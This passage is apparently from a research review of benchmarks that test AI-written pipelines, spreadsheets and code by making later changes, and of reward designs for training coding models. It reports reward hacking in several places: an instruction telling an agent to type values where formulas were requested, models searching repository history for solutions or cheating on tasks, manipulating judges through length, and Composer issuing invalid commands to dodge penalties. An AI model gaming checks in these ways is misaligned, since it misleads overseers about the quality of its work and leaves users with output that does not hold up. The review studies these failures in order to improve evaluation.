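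A different instruction described a structure for the pipeline and asked the model to add a record only if it was "not already present". Sonnet 5's pipelines compared new records with stored ones but often not with each other. In one pipeline, three sales worth 425 became four rows worth 675 when one sale appeared twice in the same delivery. With this instruction, 54.4% of Sonnet 5's pipelines were silently wrong, about the same as with no advice.

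Kothari designed the tasks to expose such faults, so the rates do not measure how often ordinary AI-built pipelines go wrong. One person wrote all 40 tasks, and every pipeline ran on the same database system, DuckDB.

### What data-engineering benchmarks check

Most benchmarks would miss these errors. Kothari audited nine benchmarks, and in seven of them agents build something worth rerunning. All seven grade it after a single run on fixed data.

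*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a separate benchmark, uses a saved copy of its data because live sources can fail or change format, which would give different models different tasks. But a saved copy also removes the changes that cause trouble in use. ArrivalBench avoids this problem by replaying the same irregular deliveries for every model.

*ELT-Bench* (2025), one of the seven, has 100 pipelines that draw on 835 source tables. An agent loads the data and transforms it into 203 new tables, which the grader compares with the right answers. In the original test by Jin, Zhu and Kang, the best agent, which ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 11.3% of the new tables right. That score is now out of date, and *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) found that faults in the benchmark had made agents look less capable than they were.

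Two other benchmarks use dbt, a tool for organising the SQL steps that transform data. For the dbt tasks in *Spider 2.0* (2024), researchers deleted some SQL files from working projects, and the agent has to replace them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) counts 68 such tasks, scored by comparing databases. The agent must fit its work into a project that others built, but nobody then changes or reruns what it wrote.

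ADE-bench compares the database before and after one run of the agent. *Introducing ADE-bench* (Chubb) credits the benchmark to Benn Stancil and dbt Labs. In April 2026, Mitra (2026) reported in *DinoAI v3.0* that the company Paradime's own agent had solved 38 of ADE-bench's 43 tasks, or 88%. That score does not measure whether the same pipelines would survive a rerun. In *What data agent benchmarks do and don't tell us*, dbt Labs concedes that benchmarks, including its own, are a poor match for agents' actual performance.

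*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) does test changed requirements. In 50 of its 210 tasks, an agent receives an existing pipeline and a new specification, and has to edit roughly a dozen files. GPT-5, the best model tested, fully completed 20% of these tasks with eight attempts at each. As with the slide-editing benchmarks, the score measures how well an agent changes work that isn't its own.

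DAComp also measures how errors spread within a pipeline. When GPT-5 built pipelines from scratch, it scored 62 out of 100 if the grader gave each step correct inputs, but 31 if a step got no credit whenever an earlier step was wrong. Earlier mistakes therefore halved the score, although the stricter rule also penalises later steps that those mistakes barely affect.

Outside ArrivalBench, Snowflake Labs' *data-eng-bench* comes closest to testing reruns. Each of its 103 tasks has 10 to 50 hidden checks, which cover idempotence, formulas and unusual cases. Some tasks ask the agent to build tables that grow with each run. Claude Opus 5, running in the data-warehouse company's own agent, solved 73.8% of the tasks per attempt and 64.1% in all three of its attempts. The agent wrote a new pipeline on each attempt rather than rerunning an earlier one. A task fails if any check fails, so we can't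 tell from the score how many pipelines broke on a rerun.

Production records suggest that the data matters at least as much as the code. An Airflow Summit talk abstract covers 400 million pipeline runs in 2025 on Astro, a commercial scheduling service. Runs failed at the same rate in the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after a team released new code. The speaker, who works on the service, concludes that teams monitor pipelines at the wrong time. But "failure" probably means that a run stopped, so a run that finished with a doubled total would count as a success. The figures also don't separate AI-built pipelines from others.

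The only direct evidence on how AI-built pipelines perform over time comes from one controlled experiment with simulated deliveries and some rerun checks in a vendor's benchmark. No published study appears to have followed such pipelines through months of real use.

### A total typed in as a number

A spreadsheet can hide a similar fault in one cell. Suppose cells B2 to B4 contain sales of 100, 200 and 300, and the cell below shows a total of 600. That cell may contain the formula `=SUM(B2:B4)`, or an agent may have worked out 600 elsewhere and typed it in. The sheet looks the same either way. If someone corrects the first sale to 150, the formula updates the total to 650, but a typed total stays at 600.

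Changing one input is one of the easiest modification tasks, because it takes seconds and a program can do it. The evaluator needs to know what the result should be, either from a trusted workbook or from a simple rule (for example, doubling every sale should double the total).

No single change reveals every fault. A formula that totals only B2 to B4 updates correctly when any of those cells changes, but it leaves out a fourth sale added in B5. To catch that mistake, an evaluator also has to add a row.

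Looking at the formulas helps too. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) calls for each input to have its own labelled cell and for formulas to contain no typed-in numbers. Anyone can check this by displaying the formulas in Excel. Accuracy is harder to check because a new problem rarely comes with test cases.

In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) had agents build financial workbooks and found that the Excel add-ins from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to enter numbers, usually correct ones, where formulas belonged. In one workbook, Claude's web version pasted in the results of a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, so nobody could trace the logic or try another assumption.

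Another workbook had formulas, but one of them added up the wrong four quarters. The quarterly figures were so similar that the answer still matched the expected one. Different figures would expose both this wrong calculation and the missing one in the earlier workbook.

### Spreadsheet benchmarks and changed inputs

Graders that compare only values can't detect either fault. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks based on business workbooks. It grades everything except the charts by comparing the calculated values with those in a reference file, so a typed-in number passes if it is right. The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 34.9% of the tasks.

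Such a grader can even encourage typed-in numbers. *SkillSpec* (2026) includes instructions that a system revised for an agent working on the earlier SpreadsheetBench. They tell the agent to write "the literal computed value" even when the user asks for a formula, because a checker that doesn't recalculate the sheet reads a new formula as an empty cell. Instructions in *DUET* (2026) instead recommend live formulas, so that the workbook recalculates when inputs change.

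*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) rejects a typed-in answer even if it is correct. Its 101 tasks require complete financial models, and graders apply up to 126 criteria to each. To pass, a workbook must have every answer right and break only a few of the other criteria. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, had the highest pass rate, at 16%.

Wrong answers explain only part of that low rate. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the medium and harder tasks, yet no agent passed more than 16% overall. The criteria also include formatting such as alignment and font colour, so the pass rate does not measure how many workbooks would still work after a change.

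One task was to model a company day by day for ten years and answer 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Cowork, answered them all correctly. Its workbook still failed because the agent had typed the dates and the ten-year period into the model, which broke when key inputs changed substantially. Of the 14 agents that ran in commercial or coding products, 11 had the same weakness on this task, so anyone who wanted a later start date or a longer forecast would have to edit the model by hand.

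Some workbooks also had warnings that would not go off if a check broke. In one by Grok 4.6, a summary cell shows "OK" unless one of the checks shows "FAIL". A broken check shows `#VALUE!` instead, so the summary still shows "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks whose summary could show "OK" while a check was broken. The fault does no harm at delivery, but it could mislead the next person who changes an input.

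Evidence from smaller problems is more encouraging. Grossman and Hsu (2026), in *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, gave Claude five business problems that they or their students had already modelled. They compared the results from Claude's models with those from the existing ones, then changed some inputs in both and compared the results again. Claude's models gave the right results each time. The problems were teaching exercises, most with fewer than 20 numbers, and Claude may have seen some of them in training. In the largest problem, Claude altered a figure in the source data, which changed the answer only in the sixth digit.

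The tables Claude added to show how results depend on the inputs were less durable. Excel can build such a table by running the whole model with each value, but Claude could not use that feature, so it condensed the model into a single formula and copied it into every row. The figures were accurate, but the copies do not update when the model's logic changes. If someone later adds a delivery charge to the main model, the table will still show profits without it until they rewrite the formula.

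## Designing a delayed test and using it in training

The result of a delayed test depends on what change it uses, who makes the change, and how the evaluator scores it. An evaluator who tried only new inputs in Claude's spreadsheet models would call them sound, but would find wrong figures in their tables after adding a delivery charge.

### Choosing the later change

Somebody needed each change in a project's real history, but turning those changes into tests takes work. For SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues left out documentation changes, pure restructuring and commits that mixed unrelated edits. For 108 of the 300 changes they kept, the developers had either changed no tests or written tests that could not distinguish a correct solution from the old code, so the researchers wrote new ones from the task descriptions. They also skipped up to 316 commits between one task and the next.

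History also favours the original developers' code, as in parse_crontab, because later commits depend on it. And if the history is public, an agent may find the next change before it writes the first one. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed one of its models' attempts at training tasks. The model searched the repository's history in 21% of attempts, even though the team had removed the later commits. In 4% it retrieved material that contained the solution, and those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. So an evaluator has to remove later commits and block internet access before the agent writes the first change.

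A hand-written change avoids the leak and can target a suspected weakness, such as the fourth filter that nobody added to the recipe website. But its writer may pick a change that suits their own idea of good design, so it helps if they have not seen any of the outputs.

The evaluator can also draw changes at random from a pool of plausible requests. The average result then estimates the effort a typical request takes, provided the pool resembles the work people will actually do. Labels such as "bug fix" are a poor guide to whether it does. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks on three characteristics: how widely the reference solution spreads across directories, how much it adds rather than removes, and how central the affected code is to the project. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two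 of the three. FEA-Bench and FeatBench both test "feature implementation", but FEA-Bench tasks add new functions or classes, while FeatBench tasks only modify existing functions. A team that mostly modifies shared code would learn little from FEA-Bench.

The result also depends on which part of the code the next change affects. In the SWE-Maintain cases where all earlier tests passed, agents benefited from their own earlier work when it had touched the functions that the next task had to modify. For each standard deviation of extra overlap, the odds of solving a task that agents had failed when starting from the developers' code were 2.2 times as high, and token use was about 14% lower. The same program can therefore look easy or hard to extend depending on the change requested, which is a good reason to request several changes per output.

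### Choosing who makes the change and what to score

Two programs that an agent modifies equally well may not be equally easy for people to maintain. A strong agent can read a small, messy program in full and make all ten tax-rate edits, while a person might take an hour and forget the refund. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* did not have people modify the code because that would have required too many developers. Even the 75 developers in the *Echoes of AI* trial were too few to detect a modest slowdown.

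A weaker agent may expose more structural problems, but not if it fails nearly everything. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a simple system called Agentless solved only 11% of SWE-Maintain's later tasks when starting from the developers' code, so its score could not fall far. It dropped 3.5 points when starting from its own code, while Claude Code, running the same model, dropped 9.5 points from 51%. Clean code also has little room to help an agent that already passes more than 90% of the tests on messy code, as in the SonarSource experiment. An agent that succeeds about half the time is more informative. Using several agents, including some that did not write the original code, also guards against code that only its author can easily modify.

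Whether the later task succeeds is the simplest score, but it ignores any extra effort the task took. The number of regressions shows damage to old behaviour, but one faulty import can break a hundred tests. Token counts mostly measure how much was read, and the time a person spends includes setup and breaks.

Time and tokens are also misleading if the evaluator averages them over finished work only. Suppose a developer attempts five easy changes and five hard ones. On well-structured code, the easy ones take 10 minutes each and the hard ones 60. On messy code, the easy ones take 12 minutes each and the developer gives up on the hard ones. The average for finished changes is 35 minutes on the well-structured code and 12 on the messy code, so the messy code appears nearly three times as easy to change.

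Comparing only the changes finished on both versions gives 10 minutes against 12, which is fair but leaves out the five failures. SWE-Maintain compares tokens this way because failed runs stop at different points. On those tasks, only one of its five systems, OpenHands, used clearly more tokens on its own code, with a median of 19% more. Another option is to count every failure as taking the full time limit. With a limit of 90 minutes, the messy code averages 51 minutes and the good code still averages 35.

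### Comparing only work that passed

To separate code debt from errors, an evaluator has to start with outputs that work. But agents produce working code more often on easy tasks, which can reverse a comparison between agents.

Suppose agent A solves 90 of 100 tasks and agent B solves only the 50 easiest. Later changes succeed 80% of the time on the 50 easiest tasks and 50% of the time on the rest, regardless of which agent wrote the code. The later success rate is then 80% for B's working programs and 67% for A's, but A's code looks less maintainable only because A also solved 40 harder tasks that B didn't.

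Comparing the agents on the 50 tasks that both solved removes this bias, but the result applies only to easy tasks. Letting agents retry until their code passes, as in BOBA-Bench, keeps more of the hard tasks, but not all. Results for all outputs are worth reporting alongside the filtered ones, because users also receive the broken programs.

### Building for the expected change

If an agent knows or can guess the later change, it can prepare for that change in a way that makes other changes harder. An agent that expects regional tax rates could write a general system of tax rules, with settings for regions, dates and product types. Adding the regional rates would then take almost no time, but anyone else working on the code would have to understand the system first.

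Suppose the extra generality saves 20 minutes when the later request is for regional rates and adds 5 minutes to any other change. A test that uses only the regional request would show a saving of 20 minutes. If that request is one of ten equally likely ones, the generality adds an average of 2.5 minutes per change (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20), not counting the time spent building it.

Drawing requests secretly from a varied pool removes most of the incentive, especially if some of them are to remove or simplify something. The pool also needs new requests from time to time, because agent developers learn which requests a public benchmark contains. SWE-CI has a similar problem within each task because its agents can read the target version's tests from the first round. EvoScore's extra weight on later rounds may therefore partly reward preparation for known requirements.

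### Ruling out errors that came first

A later change can fail because of an old bug, an unreliable test or a broken installation, and any of these would look like code debt. SWE-Maintain's safeguards, such as replaying the developers' changes and running the earlier tests first, rule out many of these cases. Pan and colleagues also discarded tasks whose results varied between runs.

Finally, they ran the new task's tests on the agent's earlier code and removed 28 of 647 pairs from the main comparison. In 10 of them, the agent had already done the new task, and in the other 18, the environment did not work well enough to tell. None of these steps can find an error that no test covers, so if such errors are more common in the agent's code, the remaining difference is an upper estimate of code debt.

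### How many pairs a test needs

In a paired test, only the pairs with different outcomes count. Let D be the share of pairs that disagree and d the difference in success rates that the evaluator wants to detect. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real difference of size d.

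In the SWE-Maintain cases that passed all earlier tests, 36 pairs succeeded only on the developers' code and 53 only on the agent's, so D is 89 ÷ 619, or 14.4%. Detecting a difference of 3 points takes n = 7.84 × 0.144 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,250 pairs. The two results would differ in about 180 of those pairs, split roughly 109 to 71.

| Difference to detect | Pairs needed if 14.4% disagree |
|---|---|
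| 5 points | 450 |
| 3 points | 1,250 |
| 2 points | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 11,300 |

With 619 pairs, SWE-Maintain had only about an even chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Detecting a 1-point difference, the average that BOBA-Bench found for checked agent code, would require a study 18 times as large if each version ran only once.

These figures treat every pair as independent, but tasks from the same repository tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pairs per repository and r is the correlation between them. SWE-Maintain's interval, which accounts for this correlation, is 6.6 points wide instead of about 6.0. That implies a multiplier of about 1.2, which raises the number of pairs needed from 1,250 to about 1,500.

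Adding new repositories helps more than adding tasks from existing ones. If r were 0.05, 50 repositories could never provide more information than 1,000 independent pairs, however many tasks each supplied. Running every task several times from each version, as BOBA-Bench does, reduces the part of the disagreement that is due to chance, so the test needs fewer tasks, though not less computing.

### When a quick measurement can replace the later change

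Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, without waiting years to see who survives. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when such a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, is valid. It must be related to the final outcome, and once researchers know its value for a patient, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not help them predict that outcome.

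For code, the treatment is the source of the program, such as a particular agent or a human developer. A complexity score would meet the criterion if:

P(later success | score, source) = P(later success | score)

Suppose later changes succeed 80% of the time on simple code and 60% of the time on complex code, whoever wrote it. If 80% of human programs and 50% of agent programs are simple, the overall success rates are 76% for human programs and 70% for agent programs. Complexity scores alone would predict that 6-point gap correctly. Now suppose later changes succeed on only 72% of the agent's simple programs. The agent's overall rate falls to 66%, which widens the gap to 10 points, but the scores would still predict 6 because they don't capture the difference between human and agent programs of the same complexity.

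The available evidence suggests that common static metrics do not meet the criterion. In the CodeThread experiments, differences in complexity and length did not predict which starting version would do better, but changes to input checks and error handling did. A metric can also improve without affecting later work. When Orlanski and colleagues used prompts to reduce erosion in SlopCodeBench, agents did not pass more checkpoints.

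A better candidate is whether the code passes all the tests from earlier tasks. The SWE-Maintain results support it for agents working on small projects, but nobody has tested it with human maintainers.

One early measurement may not be enough to predict the final outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several into one prediction. In a California job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years. An index for code might combine earlier test results, file length, changes to error handling and a reviewer's verdict. An evaluator would fit it to a few thousand follow-on tasks and could then score a new program in minutes.

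The method works only if Prentice's condition holds for the whole index and the link between the index and later success is the same for new programs as for those used to build the index. A new model may write code with different faults, which would break that link. Training a model to raise the index would make a break even more likely, so the evaluator would have to keep running some real follow-on tasks to check that the link still holds.

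### Training on tests alone

Many coding models are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks (2026)* found that work on code generation has one reward in common, functional correctness, which training systems usually measure with tests.

In a common method, the model attempts each task 16 times, and each attempt gets credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If eight attempts pass, the average is 0.5 and every passing attempt gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. The program with one copy of the tax rate therefore gets the same credit as the program with nine. Training may still improve structure by accident, for example if tidy code passes more often, but the reward doesn't directly depend on structure.

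Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, compared this reward with two others. One depended only on MyPy, a checker that looks for faults such as missing type labels in Python. The other combined MyPy with the tests. On 519 programming problems, two models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters had these results:

| Reward | 7B: passes tests | 7B: passes checker | 0.5B: passes tests | 0.5B: passes checker |
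|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 25.1% | 17.3% |
| Checker only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 4.4% | 99.8% |
| Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 30.6% | 95.6% |

Training on tests left the checker results unchanged or slightly worse. Training on the checker alone ruined the small model, and in an early experiment on security a model began producing empty programs and comments, which contain nothing for a checker to flag. The combined reward avoided both problems. But Yao and colleagues call the checker's result "maintainability", even though a program with nine correctly labelled copies of the tax rate would pass.

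### Rewards for cleaner code

Code with fewer warnings may not be better by any other measure. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) trained two Gemma 4 models on a mix of tests and code-checker results. The trained and original models each wrote four solutions per task and submitted the one that a ranking program ranked highest. The trained models' code had 6.3 and 6.7 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines than the original models' code.

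The trained models were level with the originals in seven of eight comparisons and better in one. These comparisons used measures that the ranking did not, including complexity, a model's ratings and security tests. Human ratings rose by 0.07 on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. Kadam also reviewed 124 studies of training for code quality, and only 15 measured any kind of quality besides the one the training targeted.

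A rubric can cover more than a checker. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, had an agent compare all the attempts at a task and rank the passing ones. The criteria were a suitable approach, precision, small changes, no side effects and consistency with the project. Better solutions received more of the credit. If two of four attempts pass, each passing attempt would normally get +0.5. If the agent gives them weights of 1 and 0.4, they get about +0.71 and +0.29, which keeps the total the same.

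Keeping the total constant mattered. When the researchers only took credit away from weaker solutions, the average attempt grew from 47,000 to 114,000 tokens in 30 training steps, and results became unstable.

After 28 steps, the model trained with the full method passed 62.2% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on tests alone. That gap overstates the benefit, because the tests-only model had reached 58.5% earlier and its score was falling when the researchers stopped training. The full-method model peaked at 63.4%.

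Claude Opus 5 also preferred the ranked model's code on a sample of 30 tasks, giving it an average quality score of 4.03 against 3.70. It used the same five criteria that the training had rewarded, so the result shows that the code met those criteria better, but not that it became easier to change. Grading was also slow. Claude Opus 5 took about 2,000 seconds per group of attempts in an early version, and a grader that the team trained took about 600.

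Smaller graders could reduce that cost. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents (2026)* reports that smaller models can learn to write task-specific rubrics, which flag problems such as unnecessary edits even when the tests pass. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026), the company's account of its own work, describes penalties for complexity, duplication, dead code and departures from a project's conventions. It reports a gain of 5.6 points over the base model on the Slop-Bench benchmark, but gives too little detail to judge what caused the gain.

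Models find ways around rubrics too. The Qwen Team found that judges that only read a web page's code could be manipulated through length, so it built a judge that operates the page in a browser. For repository tasks, it added a quality check on the training tasks and monitoring for cheating. The share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while honest solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve.

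### Rewards from later use

Cursor has come closest to using a delayed reward in a real product. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning users' responses to the company's coding model into rewards and producing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

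The survival studies showed that an edit that stays is weak evidence of good structure, because there may have been no need to change it. The feedback also usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, so it can't reflect a problem that appears months later.

Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues describe a way of gaming structural metrics, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to lower a complexity score.

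No published work appears to reward a model for how well later changes to its code succeed. One obstacle is the extra computing. If eight of 16 attempts pass and each of those eight then undergoes four later changes, the 32 additional agent runs roughly triple the computing. The reward would also be a weak signal of good structure, since unnoticed mistakes affected later success far more than structure did in BOBA-Bench. It would therefore mostly favour code without hidden errors, and better tests at delivery could do that with less computing.

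Predictions could replace some of the extra runs. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a shorter delay, the wait for a long coding run to finish. They predicted the run's final reward from its early steps. Training on these predictions used 52.7% fewer tokens than a method that waited, and scored 1.9 points higher. A predictor of later changes would be a surrogate index, and its developers would have to keep checking it against real changes as the model learned.

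A model could still game a reward based on real changes. If the same model writes the code and extends it, training could favour habits that only that model finds easy to follow. A model could also add general-purpose code to handle the most common training requests. Using different modifiers and new, secret changes would make both problems less likely, but the developers would still need people to try changing some of the code.
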